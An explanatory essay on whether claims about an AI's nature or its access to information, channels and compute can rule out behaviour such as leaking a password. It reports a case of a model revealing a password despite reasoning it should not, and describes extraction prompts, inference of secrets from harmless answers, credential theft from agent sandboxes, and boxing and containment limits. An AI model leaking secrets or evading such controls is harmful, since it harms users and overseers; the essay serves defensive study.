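# Limits on information and access as grounds for ruling out AI behaviour

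## What does it take to rule out something an AI might do?

People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often need to say that a system will not do something, such as disclose a customer's records or copy itself onto another machine. They give two broad kinds of reason. One concerns what the system is, such as a program, a text predictor or a tool that its makers trained to behave. The other concerns what the system can access, meaning the facts it has, the calculations it can perform and the connections it can act through. People often give both kinds of reason together, although the two need very different evidence.

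Suppose a company runs an assistant built on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. A manager asks why the assistant won't someday give a company password to a stranger. One engineer answers that the assistant only predicts text, another that its developers trained it to be discreet, and a third that nobody ever showed it the password.

All of these answers may be true. The remarks about text prediction and training are *kind-based claims*, meaning claims that a system cannot or will not do something because of what it is, how its makers built it or what they trained it to do. The remark about never having seen the password is an *access-based claim*, meaning a claim that a system cannot do something because it lacks the information, channel or computation the act requires.

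Training counts as a matter of kind here, even though it also supplies most of a model's information. An engineer who says "we trained it to be discreet" is describing a tendency of the assistant and relying on that tendency to hold in every conversation. "The password appears nowhere in the text we trained it on" would be an access-based claim, because it concerns what information reached the model.

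### Ways in and ways out

John Danaher, a philosopher of law writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes a typical AI as a sensor that takes in information, a processor that transforms it and an actuator that does something in the world. An act can fail if any of these parts lacks something it needs.

A language model has several sources of information. Its *training data* is the body of text from which it first learned. *Fine-tuning* is further training of that model on a smaller set of data, and it can add facts as well as change how the model behaves. *In-context information* is whatever the model receives as input while it runs, such as the user's message, the company's standing instructions, or a document the assistant has just opened. The claim that nobody ever showed the model a password therefore covers all of these sources, and in-context information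 changes with every conversation.

*Compute* is the amount of calculation available to train or run a system. It would matter here if the assistant had a scrambled copy of the password and had to try candidates until one matched.

A *channel* is any path by which information or influence passes between the system and the rest of the world. The chat window is one, and so is a colleague who reads the assistant's answers aloud over the phone. Engineers measure information in *bits*, where one bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities holds. A random decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so a random four-digit PIN carries a little over 13. *Channel capacity* is the most information a channel can reliably carry, in bits per use or per second. An assistant limited to yes-or-no answers sends at most one bit per answer, so it would need 14 answers to pass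 on that PIN reliably.

### A clean record is weaker than a rule-out

Ruling out an act means showing that no behaviour available to the system would produce it. The manager's question covers everything the assistant could type, including replies to requests nobody has thought of yet. A record showing that the assistant has never revealed the password is therefore not enough, because it covers only the requests the assistant has already received.

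In a joint exercise with the rival developer Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) ran a test very close to the manager's. It hid passwords in the models' instructions and then sent requests written to extract them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all achieved a perfect score of 1.000. Despite these scores, OpenAI warned against sweeping claims and said that it keeps making its evaluations harder so that it can move past any that models complete perfectly.

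A model that never reveals a secret when asked directly can still leak it through other answers. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number in context and told them never to reveal it. Across 160 direct requests, the models never did. At 95 per cent confidence, that result is still consistent with a true rate of up to nearly 2 per cent, and it applies only to requests like the ones tested. But the researchers could often work out the number from the models' ordinary answers to harmless requests. With two-digit secrets, they succeeded every time against Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit secrets, they recovered the whole number from Opus 4.6 in 82 per cent of cases, whereas a blind guess succeeds once in ten thousand.

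These are best-case figures, for random numbers whose length the researchers knew, and they did not attempt free-text passwords. For two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, they could recover numbers of four or more digits no better than chance. The refusals were genuine, but the secret leaked through behaviour that the direct requests did not test. Every model passed the direct test if "reveal" means printing the number, but most failed if it means letting a reader learn it.

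### What each reason assumes

The argument that an assistant won't reveal a password because "it only predicts text" assumes that the assistant is a text predictor and that no text predictor will produce the password. Anyone who can read the system's design can check the first premise. The second looks wrong, because typing out a password is producing text. A single counterexample would disprove it, and *Combing for Credentials* (2022) reported several text-prediction models that gave out passwords from their training data. People have long made arguments of this form about machines, and most have been wrong. The word "only" may be meant to suggest that the assistant has no wish to betray anyone, but even if that is true, it can reveal a password without such a wish.

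The argument from training is more serious, but it assumes more. It assumes that the developers trained the assistant for discretion, which their documents can confirm. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), for example, introduced a dataset meant to make models put their most trusted instructions first, including when someone is trying to extract private information. The argument also assumes that the training worked, survived any later fine-tuning, and extends to every situation the assistant will meet, including those people design to defeat it. Testers can only sample those situations. A vocabulary of ten thousand words allows 10 to the power of 40 different ten-word requests, and real inputs can run to many pages.

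Ruling out a leak because a model is discreet also assumes that a discreet model conveys nothing, and Fairoze and colleagues found evidence against this. They propose that a model told to protect a number avoids it even where any number would do, and that this avoidance leaves a pattern. Their guesses at other numbers in the same context stayed at chance. On Opus 4.6, the most emphatic instructions made the leak worse. The researchers' accuracy per digit rose from 5 per cent under a one-line instruction, no better than guessing, to 64 per cent under a long policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked strongly whatever the wording. In an open model whose training stages the researchers could compare, the remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret fell from 2.91 bits before the later stages of training to 1.37 bits after them. The explanation is not settled, because the study covered eight models and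 found no clear ordering among the leakier ones, but the findings make it harder to infer that a model trained to be discreet cannot give a secret away.

"Nobody ever showed it the password" rules out a model using the password only if the password didn't reach the model by some other route and the model can't work it out from the information it has. The second condition depends on the model's intelligence. If the password is the name of the founder's dog plus the year of incorporation, a clever assistant with access to the company website might work it out. If a machine picked the password at random, the model would have to guess, and the odds of a lucky guess depend on the password's length and are the same for every guesser.

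The company can check all this through tedious but fairly ordinary work, without judging the assistant's character. It can generate the password after the model's training has ended, so that the training data doesn't contain it. It can also keep the password out of later fine-tuning, instructions and documents, and search the logs for mistakes.

Some developers now keep digital keys out of the reach of AI agents, which are models that take actions through software tools and often need such keys to use other services. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an earlier design that kept the keys in the same container as the code the model wrote, so an attacker could get them just by persuading the model to read its own environment. The engineers considered issuing keys with narrow permissions but decided that this "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token".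 Instead, they moved the keys out of reach of the sandbox, a computing environment meant to limit what a program inside it can access. Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, offers a similar arrangement in which the real key stays on the host machine and the agent sees only a placeholder. According to VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials*, the agent in most production deployments still holds its keys, so for those systems it is false to claim that the agent has no access to them.

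Even when an AI does lack the information or access it would need for a particular act, this rules out only that act. Anthropic's design hides the repository key from the agent, so the agent cannot disclose it. The agent can still send bad code to the repository, because the connection supplies the key on its behalf.

### The burglar behind the locked door

Behaviour is what a system does, while a *disposition* is what it would tend to do if it had the opportunity. As long as a restriction works, it can prevent a behaviour without changing the disposition, just as a locked door keeps out a burglar who would still steal if he got in.

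Philosophers' usual example of a disposition is the fragility of a glass, which is disposed to shatter when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains that the glass need not actually behave in any particular way to have this disposition. It can sit on a shelf for a century and still be fragile. *On Dispositional Masks* adds that bubble wrap masks a glass's fragility without reducing it, even if nobody ever drops the glass. What actually happens therefore cannot show whether something is masking a disposition.

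If an assistant has never seen a password, a year without revealing it is no evidence of discretion. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* points out that an agent can refrain from an action only if it had the ability to perform it, so an assistant that never received the password cannot refrain from typing it. It may still have the general ability to repeat a password. Kittle, in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, notes that an agent can have a general ability without having an opportunity to use it. The access limit removes only the opportunity, just as wrapping a glass keeps it from breaking without making it less fragile.

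If somebody pastes the password into the assistant's instructions tomorrow, the access-based claim no longer holds, and what the assistant does depends entirely on its training. A sound disposition would still apply, which is a real advantage of kind-based claims, provided that someone can establish them.

A good disposition may not be enough either. In one case OpenAI published from its tests, Opus 4 correctly identified a request as a trick in its written reasoning and concluded that it should not reveal the password, but its reply contained the password. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what a model is disposed to do, but taken at face value, a system disposed to keep the secret revealed it by mistake.

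### Bostrom's version of the distinction

The best-known earlier version of this division is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts methods for keeping control of a machine far more intelligent than people into two groups. Capability control limits what the system can do, so that it poses no threat "whatever its motivations might be", in the words of Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014). Motivation selection shapes the system's motivations. Joe Carlsmith's *Option control* later drew a similar line between controlling an AI's motivations and controlling its options.

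Bostrom's groups only partly match the division between kind-based and access-based claims. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists boxing (limiting the system's contact with the world) and stunting (limiting its faculties or its information) among the capability controls. A safety claim that relies on boxing or withheld information is access-based. But the list also includes incentive methods, which arrange the system's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Danaher found these confusing because they seem to overlap with motivation selection, and the complaint is fair, since a reward restrains only a system that wants it. Tripwires, which shut a system down when it crosses some boundary, also fit awkwardly because they respond to an act or a warning sign and need not make the act impossible.

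The opposite mismatch occurs with what Bostrom calls domesticity, a form of motivation selection in which designers give a system the goal of acting only on a small scale and within a narrow context. From outside, such a system might look boxed in, but its own preferences would be limiting what it does.

Bostrom catalogued things that engineers might do to a machine, whereas kind-based and access-based claims are reasons for believing something about one. "It only predicts text" doesn't belong in the catalogue because it describes what the assistant already is. An engineer who gives that answer hopes that being a text predictor is enough to rule out the behaviour.

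## Why do claims about what a machine is so often fail?

Such claims are older than electronic computers. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Readers have usually taken her to mean that a machine can do only that. The strongest form of the argument is that every step a computer takes follows from its instructions, so it cannot produce anything its programmers did not put in.

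Alan Turing wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines surprised him "with great frequency", mostly because he had not worked out carefully enough what to expect. He blamed the view that machines cannot surprise us on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Just as a chess player can know all the rules and still lose, programmers can know every instruction in a program without knowing what it will do. In that case, "it only does what we ordered" gives them no grounds for ruling out any behaviour.

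Turing also pointed out that the Engine was a universal computer. With enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could imitate any other digital computer, so if any of them could originate something, the Engine could too. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence that would have led her to expect this ability.

Her argument fits a language model even less well. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), these models learn their own strategies during training rather than being programmed directly, and their developers don't understand how the models do most of what they do. Lovelace's claim would be sound for a lift controller small enough for an engineer to check in every possible state, but nobody can check a large language model that way.

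Turing dealt separately with "arguments from various disabilities", in which people accept that machines can do everything they have done so far but claim that no machine will ever do X. His examples of X included falling in love, learning from experience and enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought people reached these conclusions by induction from the thousands of machines they had seen. Those machines were all built for narrow purposes, and people took the narrowness to be a property of machines in general. But many of the limits came from a lack of storage, and until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare. He argued that saying machines could not behave in varied ways just meant that they had little storage.

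### What a training objective leaves open

The modern counterpart of Lovelace's argument is that training can produce only a predictor, because developers reward a language model only for predicting the next piece of text. On this view, the model picks one word at a time and has no aim beyond that word, so it cannot plan or have goals.

Developers split text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its penalty is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of one bit, and one eighth gives three. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average penalty. Because the penalty depends only on *p* and not on how the model arrived at it, a model that remembers an answer and a model that works it out get the same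 penalty if they give the same probabilities.

A single model can both recall an answer directly and work it out in steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one internal pathway went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, while another went straight from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento.

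To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to find its last digit from something like a memorised table. When asked how it got 95, it incorrectly described carrying the one, as taught in school. Nobody could have predicted the actual method from the training objective alone or learned it from the model's explanation.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

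Finding out whether a text predictor plans therefore requires examining it, and Lindsey and colleagues did this by studying how the model wrote rhyming couplets. Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because they tend to be involved in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a stand-in for part of the model, built from 30 million *features* that often correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others. The resulting diagram described the stand-in, so they treated it as a hypothesis about the real model and tested it by suppressing or boosting the same features in that model.

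Researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun, whereas a model that was improvising would have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". Similar interventions at other positions had no effect on the rhyme. When the researchers inserted a planned word of their own choosing in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70 per cent of the time.

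If planning means choosing a later word and writing the earlier ones to lead to it, this is a counterexample to the claim that text predictors cannot plan. But the planning is on a very small scale, and the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They call these cases existence proofs and do not say how common such mechanisms are.

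Later studies suggest that whether a language model plans ahead depends on the model. *What's the Plan?* (2026) used simpler methods on many models and could change a rhyme by intervening before the model reached it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* requires that one internal representation cause both the planned word and the wording that prepares for it. By that stricter standard, even large models seldom planned far ahead. Developers first train all these models to predict the next token, so that objective alone does not show whether a model plans.

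To show that a particular model never plans, someone would have to rule out every possible mechanism for planning in every context. Current tools are far from able to do this. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their methods found no problem, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because they could easily have missed one.

### The case that language models can't plan

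Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University has made the most careful case that language models can't plan. In his field, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) started from the fact that a language model spends the same time on every token. Some problems can't be solved in a fixed amount of time. A program that checks whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms, for example, may search forever if the theorem doesn't follow. They concluded that a model that answers yes or no as quickly as it answers anything else cannot be running that search, and must be retrieving something similar from its training text.

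They also had good evidence. Only about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans could be carried out and reached the goal. On Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems. GPT-4 solved only one when the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions, a change that makes no difference to a conventional planning program.

But the argument about time limits only what a model can do before it produces a single token. Proofs about how much fits into that step belong with other limits on compute. A model that writes out intermediate steps gets another round of computation for each token. The 2024 paper noted in a footnote that asking or training a model to work in steps changes the nature of the task. Developers soon did this. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) describes how they have a model write many attempts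 at a problem, score the final answers automatically and adjust the model towards the attempts that succeeded. Training then rewards correct answers as well as prediction. In the same paper, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of the Blocksworld problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. Models of this type still failed on larger problems and produced confident plans for problems that had no solution.

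Results have since improved considerably. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
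| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised some of the familiar puzzles despite the random names, so memory may have helped it there. On the four types of task it never recognised, it lost only seven solutions in total. Conventional planners are still much better at finding the shortest plan, and they use far less computing power.

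Sceptics still have some evidence on their side. In *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), the strongest models tested could accurately simulate a small grid world but could not reliably plan in it, and their success rate collapsed as the required plans got longer. But in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97 per cent on four sets of planning problems with or without an added planning program, while GPT-5.4 did much worse without one. Both are language models, so being a language model can't explain GPT-5.4's weaker results.

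In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati accepts that reasoning models can work but thinks they do something closer to retrieval than to reasoning. "There is no extra magic", he says. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses a related critique by Apple researchers as a finding about obsolete models. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wants answers to be right for the right reasons, so that people can trust them. Those reasons matter a great deal to someone who relies on a model's plans, but much less to someone trying to rule a behaviour out. If a model produces a working plan for breaking into a network, it makes little difference to the network's owner whether the model worked the plan out by reasoning or retrieved it.

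The narrower claim that language models offer no guarantees as planners still holds. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, call early methods that rely on language models to generate plans unsound and incomplete "by their very nature", meaning that they can produce invalid plans and can fail to find a plan when one exists. Corrêa and colleagues agree that language models guarantee neither soundness nor completeness. But a model without these guarantees may still succeed, and someone who can ask it a hundred times may need only one plan that works. Ruling out a harmful plan would require a guarantee that the model will fail every time.

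### New hypotheses

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap that produces a new scientific theory. The paper distinguishes *abduction*, which invents an explanation for something surprising, from *induction*, which draws general rules from many cases, and *deduction*, which works out what follows from given rules. Its test case is Einstein's general relativity.

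Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost every observation of its time. Astronomers attributed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction could not have produced the axioms of general relativity either, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy holds that Einstein reached them by imagining what a falling person would feel, and that a language model has no physical experience to draw on.

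Zahavy identifies a missing mechanism and explains why it should matter, which makes this a much better argument than "it only predicts text". But the argument relies on a reconstruction of how one person made one discovery, which doesn't prove that there was no other way to make it. Zahavy concedes that a model might notice the conflict between Newton's physics and the theory of electromagnetism. A model could also learn a good deal about falling from what people have written about it, though nobody knows how much.

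Zahavy proposes adding a *world model*, a simulated environment in which a system can act and see what happens. If that would work, the obstacle is a missing source of experience, and the claim will no longer hold once someone supplies one, much as the disabilities Turing discussed disappeared when machines gained more storage. Zahavy tailors the proposal to the physical sciences, so the AI mathematics of 2026 is only indirectly relevant to it. A more direct test would be to train a model only on text from before 1907, when Einstein had the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and see whether the model proposes it too. Success would refute the claim, but failure would count only against that model and perhaps others like it, and would not show that every language model must fail.

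### Arguments that prove too much

Some arguments about what machines are would also rule out people. In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design ever better successors, was impossible. He claimed that there is no such thing as general intelligence, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a point-by-point rebuttal by Eliezer Yudkowsky (MIRI 2017).

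The theorem is true, but it counts every possible problem equally, including those with no pattern to find. Yudkowsky explained this with coin flips. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, a thousand heads in a row don't help predict the next flip. Laplace's rule of succession instead assumes that the coin has some fixed bias, which could be anything. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next flip at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), or 1001/1002 after a thousand heads and no tails. It gains nothing and loses little on a fair coin, and it does well on any biased one. The real world is full of patterns, so some methods are more general than others.

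Yudkowsky recommends asking of any such argument, "Why doesn't your argument rule out humans?" The claim that a system trained only to predict text cannot plan does badly on this test, because natural selection rewarded only leaving descendants and still produced people who plan cathedrals. Zahavy's argument passes because people have bodies, but that does not make it correct. Yudkowsky also warns that a limit is not reassuring merely because it exists, since a supernova is not infinitely hot but nobody could survive one.

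### A predictor built to have no goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also wants to rely on what a system is, but does not think being a text predictor is enough. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn that a model trained to imitate people may pick up human drives, including self-preservation. They propose building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The training objective would not depend on interaction with the real world. The system could also make predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist, so that it could not gain from steering events.

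Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formalised part of this mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Predictor would learn from statements labelled to distinguish what someone claimed from what is true. Training would never reward it for the consequences of its answers, a condition they call consequence-invariance.

They also address the problem that many mechanisms can get the same training score. They group possible Predictors into bands by score and ask how many in each band would be dangerous. To cause serious harm without being caught, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger consistently across many related questions. They argue that such coordinated errors are rare among the Predictors training might start from, and that nothing in training makes them more likely. Given those assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce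 a dangerous Predictor.

The result's stated limits are that it does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and that the labelling step is so far a list of requirements without a finished algorithm. To rely on the proof, someone would need to build the system and show that the proof's assumptions hold there, above all that dangerous Predictors are rare.

Even then, the proof would cover only the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that it does not rule out using the Predictor inside a system that pursues goals. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which a surrounding program proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor forecasts the results, and a further layer compares the forecast with safety thresholds before allowing the action. The combined system can therefore install software even if the Predictor has no goals.

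### When a claim about the mechanism holds

A claim about what a machine is can succeed if it rests on a proven property of the mechanism that survives routine changes to AI systems, such as adding tools and memory or training them further. Turing discussed one such result, which he had helped to establish in the 1930s. For any digital computer, even one with unlimited storage, there are yes-or-no questions about the behaviour of computers that it will answer wrongly or never answer. Retraining an AI system or connecting it to another computer may let it answer some of these questions, but the resulting system is still a computer, so there will be others it fails to answer correctly.

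No system will ever be able to predict the behaviour of every possible program, but this limit rules out very little that people worry about. For example, a system may still be able to break into a particular program.

The "LLM-Modulo" design that Kambhampati and colleagues recommended in 2024 is a more practical case. A language model suggests plans, and a separate program called a verifier releases only those that pass its checks. If the verifier is sound, the combined system cannot release an invalid plan, however poor the model is at planning. Further training or more memory may change what the model suggests, but not what the verifier accepts. The guarantee depends on how accurately the verifier describes the world, and a valid plan can still be harmful. The guarantee also lapses if someone gives the model a tool that lets it act without going through the verifier.

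## Why does missing information bind every system, however intelligent?

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, proved in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that nobody, however skilled or well equipped, can break certain encrypted messages. These messages have *perfect secrecy*, which means that someone who intercepts one learns nothing new about its contents. A cipher achieves this if its key is random, as long as the message and never reused.

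Suppose a company wants to send the PIN 4071. It picks the random key 8356, adds the two numbers digit by digit without carrying, and sends 2327. Someone who intercepts 2327 and subtracts 8356 digit by digit, without borrowing, gets 4071. But subtracting the key 3438 gives 9999, and each of the 10,000 possible PINs has exactly one key that produces it. Since every key was equally likely, seeing the message doesn't make any PIN more likely than it was before. A computer could try every key in well under a second, but the result would just be a list of all the possible PINs.

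A key that is reused or too short reveals information about the PIN. If the company sends a second PIN with the same key, anyone can subtract one encrypted message from the other and learn the difference between the PINs. If the key has only two digits, at most a hundred PINs fit the message. Long single-use keys are inconvenient, so most everyday encryption uses short keys and relies on the amount of computing needed to find them, which is weaker protection.

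Shannon is better known for his 1948 paper, which founded information theory. According to the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie (2015), both papers grew out of a classified report on cryptography that Shannon wrote in 1945. The theory applies to any secret and any observer, including an AI system.

### Thinking adds no information

Information theory measures uncertainty about a quantity X by its *entropy*, H(X) = Σ P(x) log₂(1/P(x)). If X has 2ⁿ equally likely values, its entropy is *n* bits. The *mutual information* between X and Y is

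I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once someone knows Y. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, gives the example of a program that takes a random 32-bit number and prints its last five bits. A reader starts with 32 bits of uncertainty about the number and ends with 27, so the mutual information is 5 bits. As lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state, mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Perfect secrecy is the case where a message and its encrypted version have zero mutual information.

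Now let X be a secret, Y everything a reasoner has observed, and Z whatever the reasoner works out. The *data processing inequality* states that if Z is computed from Y alone, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The reasoner may also flip coins along the way, as long as the coins have nothing to do with X.

Xie, in *Lecture 4*, a set of slides for a university course, proves the inequality by splitting the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two ways:

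I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already knows Y. Z comes from Y alone, so it adds nothing and the term is zero. Setting the two lines equal then gives I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). Mutual information is never negative, so I(X;Z) cannot be larger than I(X;Y).

In Xie's words, "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". People can still learn by thinking, as when a detective rereads the case notes and finally names the culprit. The notes already pointed to the culprit, though, so information theory counts that information as present from the start. The theory deliberately assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it has seen, which is the assumption Turing objected to. A real reasoner can do no better than this ideal one, so anything ruled out for the ideal reasoner is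 also ruled out for the real one.

No reasoner can get more information out of data than the data contain, but intelligence still affects how much of it a reasoner extracts. Someone who wants to know how biased a coin is can keep only the number of heads and ignore the order of the flips, and Xie shows that this loses no information about the bias. A careless reasoner might remember only the last flip and lose nearly all of that information.

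The inequality also explains why the leaks that Fairoze and colleagues found were possible. The models had the secret numbers in their context, so even harmless answers could depend on them. If nothing the models had seen had depended on the numbers, no analysis of the answers could have beaten a blind guess.

### The odds of guessing a key

Suppose someone picks an *n*-bit key at random, and a system then receives one of at most 2ᵏ possible messages about it, such as a string of *k* binary digits. The system has one best guess for each message, so it has at most 2ᵏ guesses in total, and it can succeed only if the key is one of them. There are 2ⁿ equally likely keys, so the chance that the system produces the right one is at most 2ᵏ/2ⁿ, or 2^(*k*−*n*).

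For a 128-bit key with no leak, the chance of guessing correctly in one try is 2^(−128), or one in 3.4 × 10³⁸. If 40 bits leak, the chance rises about a trillionfold to 2^(−88), or one in 3.1 × 10²⁶. Smith points out that *m* guesses are at most *m* times as likely to succeed as one guess. After the 40-bit leak, a system that checked a billion guesses a second for a century would therefore have about one chance in a hundred million of finding the key. If 88 bits leak, 40 remain, and the same system would need at most about 18 minutes.

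The limit also holds when some values of the secret are more likely than others. *Fuzzy Extractors*, a paper on making keys from fingerprints and other noisy data, proves that a leak with at most 2ᵏ possible values multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most 2ᵏ, whatever that chance was beforehand. A bad password is much easier to guess even before a leak. If an attacker's first guess is right one time in a thousand, five leaked bits could raise that to 32 in a thousand.

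### Forty bits on average is a different matter

The guessing bound requires *k* to limit how many different messages the system could receive. It fails if *k* is the average mutual information. Smith's counterexample, applied to a 128-bit key, is a program that prints the whole key if the key is divisible by eight and otherwise prints the number 1. Seven times out of eight the output reveals almost nothing, so the mutual information is only about 16 bits. Putting 16 into the formula would give a guesser a 2^(−112) chance of finding the key, but the program prints the key one time in eight. A program that always prints the last 17 bits leaks slightly more by the same measure, but leaves a guesser with a chance of only 2^(−111).

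Knowing the average leak still limits how often a guess can succeed. By *Fano's inequality*, which Xie also proves, the chance that a single guess at a random *n*-bit secret is wrong is at least (*n* − I − 1)/*n*, where I is the mutual information. For a 128-bit key and an average leak of 40 bits, a guess fails at least 68 per cent of the time. This allows a success rate of up to 32 per cent, which is far higher than one in 3.1 × 10²⁶.

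*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines a measure, *maximal leakage*, meant to avoid this problem. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the leak can raise someone's chance of guessing the secret, or anything that depends on the secret, so a leak of *ℓ* bits multiplies that chance by at most 2^*ℓ*. Like mutual information, maximal leakage is zero only if the leak is independent of the secret, and further processing of the leak cannot increase it. It is never smaller than mutual information. By this measure, Smith's first program leaks about 125 of the 128 bits, which fits much better with what the program does.

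The easy way to design a restricted system safely is to limit the length of the message. A message of exactly 40 binary digits cannot leak more than 40 bits by either measure. An estimate that a system leaks 40 bits "on average" needs much more scrutiny.

### Why nobody has to read the program

None of these results depends on how the reasoner works. This is a large advantage, because there are limits on what anyone can find out by examining programs. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) proved a theorem about sets of numbers. Computer scientists now usually state it in terms of programs: for any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

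In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this kind of reasoning to harm. Suppose a checker could tell whether running any given program on any given input would harm people. For any program T, we could write a new program that runs T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. Using the checker on the new program would show whether T finishes. But Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle this for every program, so the checker cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing it.

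The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers care about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER added that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that formal verification, which means proving that software meets a specification, works only for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted.

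CSER seems right that the theorem doesn't stop anyone from proving that one particular AI is safe. In practice this helps little with large language models, because nobody can yet produce such a proof for one.

The 2021 argument also uses "contained" in a special sense, to mean that the program is stopped when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise left to run. No algorithm can tell the harmful runs from the harmless ones, but an operator who cuts every connection doesn't have to. Alfonseca and colleagues mention complete isolation, for instance in a cage that blocks radio signals, but object that it would give up the machine's benefits. Their proof itself depends on isolation, because it needs the running of T to be harmless in itself. They justify this with a claim about access, that a Turing machine, the abstract computer in which they state the proof, is cut off from the external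 world.

The data processing inequality holds for every way of getting from Y to Z, so applying it doesn't require knowing which program does the computing. The limit is the same for all programs, including those nobody has written yet, and it would hold even for an imaginary reasoner that could solve Turing's problem. If a company replaces its assistant with a far better one, the limit stays the same unless the new assistant has information the old one didn't.

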